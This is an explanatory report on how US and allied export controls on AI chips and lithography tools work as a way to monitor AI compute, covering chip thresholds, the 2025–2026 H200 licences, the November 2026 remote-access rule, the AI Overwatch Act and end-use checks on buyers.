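# Export controls as a way to monitor AI compute: US chip licensing and allied controls on lithography tools

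## How AI chips are made and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. States have long used them for weapons and for "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the dual-use controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). On 7 October 2022, BIS extended these rules to advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the equipment that makes semiconductors (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

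AI chips perform most of the computation used to train and run AI models. AI compute is the processing power they supply, mostly in data centres. The main aim of US export controls was to keep that power from China, but the controls also leave a partial record of where AI compute is and who holds it. An exporter who needs a licence has to declare what it is shipping, to whom and for what purpose, and officials can check. How complete the record is depends on how chips are made and sold, and on when someone has to report them to an official.

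### From the lithography machine to the cloud customer

Nvidia designs the B300, a recent AI processor, in California but owns no chip factory. The physical supply chain starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other firms' designs, buys these machines and uses them to make the B300. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips.

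The processor needs fast memory beside it. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips use: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 on the older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a form of packaging called CoWoS. Demand for CoWoS has exceeded supply since 2023. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, which relays findings from the market researcher TrendForce, describes customers looking for capacity elsewhere and mentions two other packaging firms, SPIL and Amkor.

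All this takes months. In Epoch AI's model, processor dies leave fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens roughly eight weeks before. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of HBM and CoWoS supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor output, because phone and PC chips are made in the same factories. (The explorer gives a lower figure for CoWoS, 80 to 85 percent, after TSMC expanded.) So a count of memory stacks or packaging capacity is a more direct indicator of the number of AI chips than a count of silicon wafers.

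After packaging, server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the chips into racks and sell them, directly or through distributors and resellers, to data-centre operators around the world. The operator may be Microsoft or a little-known company with one hall of machines. The final customer rents time on the chips over the internet and never handles them.

With few suppliers, a government has few companies to question, but those companies don't necessarily know who their customers are. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC's foundry business is the most concentrated in the world, and Huawei is one of the best-known names on any US restricted list. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out further checks for foundries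 and packaging firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

### When a shipment needs a licence

Export controls apply to an item only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over it. *Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) extends that authority to almost everything physically in the United States, US-origin goods wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods. A foreign product usually falls under the rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few embargoed or terrorism-listed destinations. A foreign machine worth $1 million with $200,000 of controlled American parts would normally be outside the rules if shipped to Brazil but covered if shipped to Iran. For some chipmaking tools bound for China, the threshold is zero, so a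 single listed American chip inside the machine brings it under the rules unless an exemption applies.

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can also cover a foreign product if American technology, software or equipment was used to make it. This is how US law can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this kind of authority in December 2024.

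Goods can be subject to the EAR, as a pencil in Ohio is, without needing an export licence. The next step in working out whether they need one is to check the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* explains that the list has ten categories of goods, each divided into the same five groups, and a code for every entry. The main entry for AI chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the remaining digits identify the entry and the type of control. Computers that contain such chips have their own entry, 4A090, and chipmaking tools have codes that begin with 3B. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

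For most listed goods, the exporter then looks up the destination in a chart that lists countries against reasons for control. An X means the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. In BIS's example, a $10,000 item is going to Chad, which has an X under national security. The exception for low-value shipments covers that item only up to $5,000, so the exporter has to find another exception or apply for a licence.

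A separate country rule for AI chips covers three groups of countries. One of them, Country Group D:5, is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS extended the rule to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026, citing the risk of diversion, the movement of chips to an unauthorised person, place or use. Buyers whose ultimate parent is American are exempt from the new requirement if the seller files reports.

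An export can require a licence because of who the buyer is, even when the destination country alone would not trigger one. The Entity List, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names foreign companies, people and addresses that officials reasonably believe to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides who goes on the list, under a rule that BIS publishes. The restriction applies if a listed party has any of several roles in the deal, including purchaser or intermediary.

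A listed company can get around a list of names by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties hold 50 percent or more. It then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS also publishes an Unverified List of parties whose bona fides it could not verify, according to its *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*.

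Then there is end use, what the buyer will do with the item. An exporter who knows that an item subject to the EAR is going into chemical weapons needs a licence for any country in the world, however ordinary the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, applies the same legal form to data centres. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are destined for a data centre, anywhere, that will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent a significant volume of computing power. (The rule speaks of "super intelligence" chips, following an executive order that put that term in place of "artificial intelligence".)

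These obligations still apply after the first sale. Moving a chip from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export, and selling it to another firm inside Singapore is an in-country transfer. Either can require a licence, just as the original export did. Shipping a chip through a third country does not change its legal destination.

BIS had previously advised that renting out a chip's computing power fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the November rule a significant exception to that advice. It adds that BIS had earlier backed a bill to give the agency authority over remote access, apparently assuming that it needed such a law.

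### Who does the work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the US licences and generally writes the rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS officials can also make end-use checks abroad, before a licence or after a shipment, following the host country's laws as far as possible. BIS has few such officials, and Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes an agency with a relatively small budget and outdated technology. Avellar judges that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully close the gap.

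Exporters do most of the checking. They classify the product, screen the buyer, keep the records and apply for the licence. US customs officers see the export declarations and can hold cargo at the port. The Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a company or bar it from exporting.

In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs decides on licences for ASML's controlled machines, and the customs service handles the applications. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry writes the rules and licenses the exports. Official records of who owns which chipmaking machine are therefore split among the US, Dutch and Japanese governments.

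### Denial and monitoring

The same licence requirement can be used to deny someone an item and to monitor where the item is and how it is used, though these two aims can conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged the monitoring aim in a rule on sanctioned parties, which says that end-user requirements and Entity List additions "allow for the monitoring of items".

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses a licence, it learns that a certain buyer wanted a certain number of chips. The licensing process then produces no further records, and if the buyer turns to smugglers, BIS has to find the chips by investigation. An approval can produce far more information. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.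 Under the conditions in the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume that went to US customers, every shipment needed testing before it left the United States, and the recipient had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

Every licensed sale gives officials a named recipient, a quantity and a set of promises to check. According to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling H200 chips under licence. Officials therefore no longer get this information about Chinese compute from H200 sales.

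Blocking exports can still leave officials well informed about where an item is if it is large and rare. An EUV lithography machine is the size of a bus, and ASML is the only supplier. The machine also needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. ASML has never delivered one to China, so the number delivered there is known to be zero. Chips are harder to track because they fit in hand luggage.

### Four questions for a monitor

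Someone monitoring AI compute wants to know where the chips are, who uses them, what they are used for, and how many more can be made. Avellar sorts verification methods by location, end user and end use, which correspond to the first three questions. The fourth question is about the manufacturing end of the supply chain.

Sellers, server makers and distributors can report where a chip went until it is delivered. After that, the data-centre operator knows where it is. Officials can visit the data centre, which works but takes a lot of labour, or they can time how quickly the chip responds to trusted servers to work out the farthest it could be from them. Avellar notes that the timing method offers little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where they can easily go missing. Nvidia has announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt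 software that can track the location of their processors.

Knowing where a chip is reveals little about who is using it. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The exporter knows who bought the chip, but only the data-centre operator knows which customers use it. The November rule is aimed at this gap. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns those customers, and to treat a refusal as a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping.

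The hardest thing to establish is what the chips are used for. The customer knows, but the operator has at best a hint from how many chips the customer books and for how long. Avellar suggests that exporters compare a buyer's declared use with corporate records and other public evidence of its business. That check would catch a property company ordering a thousand AI servers, but not an AI company training a model it has promised not to train.

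To estimate future supply, the monitor looks at the foundry, the memory makers, the packagers and the toolmakers that supply them. Epoch AI estimates component supply without licensing data, using TSMC's revenue, reported packaging capacity and the memory companies' disclosures. The 16-week lag also helps, because most of the chips that will ship over the next three months are already in production. Chinese factories disclose less, so deliveries of foreign chipmaking tools, which the Dutch and Japanese ministries license, matter more as evidence there.

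The present rules arrived in stages.

| Date | Turning point |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse |
| October 2022 | The Bureau of Industry and Security imposes controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment |
| July and September 2023 | Japanese and then Dutch licence requirements for further chipmaking tools take effect |
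| December 2024 | The Bureau of Industry and Security widens its rules on foreign-made items and chipmaking tools and adds names to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | The Bureau of Industry and Security issues the due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers, and a worldwide AI chip licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, that it never enforces |
| January 2026 | The Bureau of Industry and Security moves certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review |
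| November 2026 | The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts remote access, adds five countries to the chip licence requirement and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders clear the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts for the annual defence bill, which The Business Times reports still has to pass |

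## Deciding which chips need a licence, and what a licence reveals

Exporters classify their own chips before the government hears of a sale. If a chip falls below the licensing limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may never receive a document about the sale, so how much of the market BIS can see through licensing depends on where the limit is set.

### Measuring a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations (how many binary digits each number takes up). Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

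Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and its score comes out the same. Where the scores differ, the highest one counts. The B300 manages about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes 36,000 TPP, but Nvidia designed it to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which companies use to run finished models cheaply. At roughly 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second the score is 54,000, and that is the figure that matters for export. (Manufacturers often advertise higher speeds, which assume that the chip can skip over zeros. The official calculation leaves that out.)

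The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the processor silicon in square millimetres. The H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS introduced this measure in October 2023 to stop buyers from getting round a limit on TPP by wiring together many small chips that each scored below it.

Entry 3A090 on the control list covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Entry 4A090 covers servers containing these chips, so a seller can't avoid the rule by shipping a whole server. Matching entries that end in ".z" cover servers that fall under a different code because they have encryption functions.

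### Designing under the limit

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that had both a score of at least 4,800 and a link to neighbouring chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and it later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. A year after the first rule, BIS dropped the link test and relied on TPP and density, which stopped sales of both modified chips. The scores below are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds and chip sizes.

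| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Position for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Slower link; free of the limit until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Slower link; free of the limit until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Under the 2023 limits; licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
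| B300 | 54,000 | about 34 | Not eligible for case-by-case review |

The H20 is the clearest example. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, and its density is just under the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP would have needed a licence. But its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100's. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal when a company is running a finished model for its users. In April 2025 BIS wrote to Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence. By then Nvidia had been selling it in China for more than a year, and because those sales needed no licence, BIS has no licensing record of them.

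A few months later the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That figure still appears in reports about later sales of other chips, including CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to*, although the terms for the H200 were different.

### From application to licence

An exporter applies through BIS's online system and must give the chip's control-list code, the quantity and price, a technical description, and the name and address of everyone in the deal: the purchaser, any intermediary, the company that will receive the goods, and the end user if that is someone else. The exporter must also say what the end user will do with the chips. Lying on the form is a crime, so prosecutors can bring charges later even if nobody checked the claim at the time.

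BIS has nine days to deal with an incomplete application or pass a complete one to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the case goes to a joint body, the Operating Committee for Export Policy, and a department that loses there can appeal as far as the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time officials spend waiting for the applicant to answer a question or for someone to visit the buyer.

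Each licence requirement comes with a review policy that sets the starting point for officials. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to give them a reason to approve the licence. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, the use and the proposed safeguards with no presumption for or against approval, at least formally.

An approved licence lists the parties and the quantity, and it normally lasts four years. It may carry conditions, such as a ban on resale or a requirement to report deliveries. When goods leave the United States, the exporter puts the licence number on the customs declaration, so officials can check each shipment against the approved amount. The exporter must keep its records for five years and hand them over on request.

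Once it approves a licence, the government knows the maximum number of chips the buyer may receive, and later how many have been shipped. It doesn't know from this whether the buyer ever switched them on.

The US government has much less information about licence-free exports. A German cloud company with no Chinese owners or large Chinese customers can buy thousands of H200s without the seller having to apply for a licence. If the servers fly straight from a factory in Taiwan to Frankfurt, US customs doesn't receive an export declaration either. The chips may show up in Nvidia's accounts, but only as part of a regional total that doesn't show where they are.

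### The H200 licences

The H200 uses the H100's processor with more memory, so it has the same TPP of 15,800, more than six times that of the H20. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 policy then opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that officials set the limit to fit existing products.

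Besides the volume cap, US testing and customer screening already described, an applicant had to show that the sale would not take production capacity away from American customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns in* described the government's charge on sales as up to 25 percent of the revenue. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China, Raising Questions Over*, which carries a Reuters report, describes it more precisely as a 25 percent tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China.

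The detour through the United States helps with monitoring. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so without the testing condition the chips could have gone directly to China. The condition meant that each chip had to pass through US customs and then a laboratory, where someone could count it, and that the exporter had to declare it again when it left the country. Few other AI chips sold abroad are recorded this thoroughly.

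The drafting of the conditions inspires less confidence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback on planned* reports that, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comment. The Chinese companies, which the conditions were supposed to restrain, sent back edits. It isn't clear whether the department adopted any of them.

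Licence applications are normally confidential. The Commerce Department confidentially gave Congress a list of H200 applications and their status, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to*. The public saw the numbers only on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released them under a power in the export control statute. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

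The files cover December 2025 to May 2026 and include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has named all four as Chinese military companies. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China, disclosure* shows that half of Tencent's total was a separate AMD order for a subsidiary called Orient Power Holdings. Anyone who searched the file for "Tencent" alone would have missed that order. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to use intermediaries that may be fronts for smuggling. If that is right, the applications gave officials the names of those intermediaries.

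Approvals were a poor guide to shipments. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), BIS had approved all of those 879,000 chips by 11 May, but none had shipped. Deliveries had begun by July. For the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed products from its Hopper generation. That generation includes other products besides the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* points out.

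By then the main obstacle was China's government, which had restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese firms were short of computing power. Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Assuming an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 to 96,000 chips. That is roughly consistent with several companies holding 10,000 each, but it is far fewer than 600,000, which would cost at least $15 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the Reuters figure is too high. Licensing files could help settle this because they track shipments against approvals, but the published ones stop in May.

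Counting chips in China is also harder because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip that lands there has legally been exported to China. Chinese customs then decides whether it goes on to a data centre in Shanghai or stays in a warehouse. An analyst who assumed that every H200 shipped to China was running there could overcount by hundreds of thousands of chips.

Licence records also may not show who ends up with the chips. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October, despite being on a US blacklist. That purchase would appear in licensing records only if someone had applied in the university's name.

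Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped its licensed Hopper sales to China. Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS can still ask what happened to the chips already shipped.

### Five more countries, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Until 19 November 2026, a seller could generally send H200s to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil without a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent and raised no other warning sign. Sellers now need a licence. An application to supply a Malaysian data centre, for example, has to name the buyer and the number of chips, and BIS can refuse it. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers sales within each country, so a Malaysian firm needs a licence to resell its servers to another firm in Malaysia.

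The exemption for American-owned buyers probably removes much of the trade from licensing, since American cloud companies are among the biggest buyers of AI chips. Officials still learn about exempt sales from exporters' reports, but they give up the chance to stop them. How much they learn depends on whether exporters file properly, and it is too early to judge that after three weeks.

The rule doesn't cover chips that arrived before it took effect, unless someone resells them or puts them to a restricted use. So the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accumulating records of new deliveries to Malaysia but has no equivalent records of the chips already there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five already covered. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. Smugglers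 can move to a sixth country faster than officials can write a rule, but the power to add countries shortens the delay.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates, which requires a licence unless every party to the deal is on a preapproved list. The Emirates had already been receiving chips under licence. In late 2025 the Commerce Department approved tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Officials do most of their checks on a preapproved buyer at the start, and how much they learn after that depends largely on whether they check again.

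The same November rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025 to require licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easy terms for close allies and quotas for most other countries. A typical quota was 790 million TPP per country over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. To administer the quotas, BIS would have needed a running total of the computing power sold to each country, which would have been the closest thing to a world register of AI chips that any government had planned.

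In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November text removes most of what was left, including a control on the trained parameters of AI models and a programme that let vetted data centres receive chips without a separate licence each time. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so BIS still claims authority over an H200 shipped from Taiwan to Germany.

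### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the executive. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, in response to the H200 decision. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared the bill to Congress's oversight of arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reports that his committee approved the bill in January 2026, in a version that would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, to China for at least two years.

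The fullest public text is the June 2026 version, which Mast (2026) offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It sorts chips into two classes. "Covered" chips meet the existing TPP and density limits or have memory faster than 1,400 gigabytes a second. The H20's memory is nearly three times that fast, so this test closes the gap that Nvidia used. "Restricted" chips are the more powerful ones, with either a TPP of at least 21,000 or both a density of at least 21 and a TPP of at least 1,600. BIS would have to refuse every application to sell restricted chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

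Under these limits, the B300 is restricted, while the H200, with a density of 19.4, is covered but not restricted. But any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 becomes restricted at a much lower TPP of 4,800, or at 2,400 or 1,600 if its density is high enough. Nvidia therefore could not release a new chip with a TPP of 20,900 and sell it to China under the H200's terms.

For a covered chip, BIS would have to send two congressional committees a copy of the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. These documents would name the end user, the quantity and the conditions. BIS would also have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, and that the sale would not erode America's lead in total installed computing power. To support the second claim, officials would need an estimate of China's total computing power,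 which licensing records don't supply.

Congress could block a sale only by enacting a joint resolution. The President could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. If the President wants a sale, the 30 days would mostly give Congress information. That would still be a considerable change from 2026, when the public waited six months to learn what BIS had approved.

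The June text would also cancel every existing licence for covered chips to these countries. BIS would then have to refuse each new application within one business day, and this would continue until two weeks after the Commerce Department delivered a strategy on AI competition with China. During that time exporters would have little reason to apply, so BIS would learn less about who in China wants chips. The bill would drop some licence requirements for trusted American companies that keep control of their chips abroad, in exchange for annual audits or attestations. Each of these companies would also have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States.

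Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House passed a defence bill without comparable limits (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so the two chambers had to negotiate. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act on 3 December, the last of the leaders whose consent the negotiators needed. The Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking tools, went in with it.

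As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text. Maggie Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that the chip bills had changed little and that sales of Blackwell-class chips to China would stop for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips and on remote access to them. The June draft had both a permanent ban and a temporary one, which may explain why the two accounts differ, but this can't be confirmed until the bill is published. Both chambers still have to pass the defence package, as Congress has done every year for half a century, and the President has to sign it.

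## Checking buyers and inspecting sites

An application for an export licence names a buyer and a use, and either may be false. Exporters are the first to check who the customer is. BIS can follow up with an end-use check, but it visits very few buyers, so most of what it knows about a customer comes from the company that wants to make the sale.

### How exporters identify a customer

The quickest check is to look up the customer on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the restricted-party lists of several US departments. This catches a listed company that orders under its own name, but not a shell company that a smuggler set up. A shell company has a registration and a bank account but little business of its own, and can be set up in days.

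An exporter checking a shell company has to find out who owns it. Avellar recommends software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies, but warns that it works only for screening before the sale, not for ongoing monitoring. Some public registers name a company's directors but not its ultimate owners, and an owner can have a nominee hold shares on their behalf. Patient research can reveal more. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped the ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer, although the company was already under US scrutiny.

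Exporters must also look for what BIS calls red flags, signs that a buyer may not be what it claims. Some have been on BIS's list for decades, such as a customer who turns down the installation and training that normally come with a product, or a freight company that appears as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS published red flags for AI chips, including a buyer that never bought advanced chips before the October 2022 controls and a data centre that can't show it has the power and cooling to run the chips.

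A buyer's electricity supply is a useful check because a fake company rarely has a large one. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so an order for 1,000 chips needs roughly 1.3 megawatts before cooling. A rented office can't supply that much, so if it is the buyer's only address, the chips must be going somewhere else.

An exporter who sees a red flag has to resolve it, apply for a licence or drop the sale. Under the export rules, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and it can't escape liability by choosing not to ask. It may still lose the order by asking. The threat of a fine gives it a reason to ask, and that threat has grown. According to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of BIS, penalties across all controlled products totalled $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Nvidia's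 licensed sales to China in a single quarter were worth more than seven times the 2025 total.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, or 50 per cent rule, covers companies that are at least half owned by listed parties. It is suspended, but if it were in force, exporters would in practice have to research who owns a buyer, because finding no match on the screening list would no longer be enough.

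National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that stakes held by different listed parties are added together, so a distributor falls under the rule if one listed party owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20 per cent. Coverage also passes down a chain of companies. If a listed firm owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the listed firm's economic interest in B is only a quarter, but B is still covered because A is itself restricted and holds half of it. Control without sufficient ownership does not trigger the rule. A company whose only listed shareholder holds 49 per cent stays outside it, even if that shareholder can appoint the whole board, which gives lawyers an obvious way to structure holdings to avoid the rule.

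If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest applies, even if the owner subject to it has the smaller stake. Another warning sign, Red Flag 29, applies when an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of the customer but doesn't know how much. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, the exporter must then find out or apply for a licence.

None of this is in force as of early December 2026. The United States suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, in return for China suspending its rare-earth export restrictions. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). The text of the rule hasn't changed, and the restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

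Lawyers' advice about the suspension period is not entirely reliable. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that Red Flag 29 still applies, but this is doubtful because BIS's red flags are in Part 732 of its regulations, which the suspension amends.

The gap is smaller for AI chips, because selling them to a company with a Chinese parent generally requires a licence anyway, whether or not the parent is on a list. The suspension matters more for other goods, including many components and less advanced chipmaking tools. It also shows that governments can trade away a source of information about buyers in a negotiation about minerals.

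### What happens in an end-use check

BIS carries out two kinds of checks itself. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the buyer before BIS decides on the application, to confirm that the company exists and could plausibly use what it is ordering. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as declared. BIS can also verify shipments that needed no licence, as long as the goods are subject to its rules, so officials can learn about chips that don't appear in the licensing records.

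The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives the fullest public description of the procedure. It examined checks related to Russia and Belarus. Export compliance specialists in Washington use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to choose targets for the checks. Of the eight specialists the auditors interviewed, one searched transactions from the past 12 months and another went back five years. None had carried out a risk assessment, and most did not know about or use the document that defines a high-risk transaction. The specialists searched millions of shipping records manually and with spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

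Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for the licence and its conditions, the export declaration, the air waybill or bill of lading, the purchase order or invoice, and a description of the product, with pictures if possible. An export control officer, a BIS official posted to a US embassy or consulate, then goes to the site and tries to account for the goods. For a shipment of AI servers, a proper count would involve matching the serial numbers on the exporter's list to the machines in the hall. The auditors found that BIS had no detailed procedure for a whole check, so how thorough the count is probably depends on the officer.

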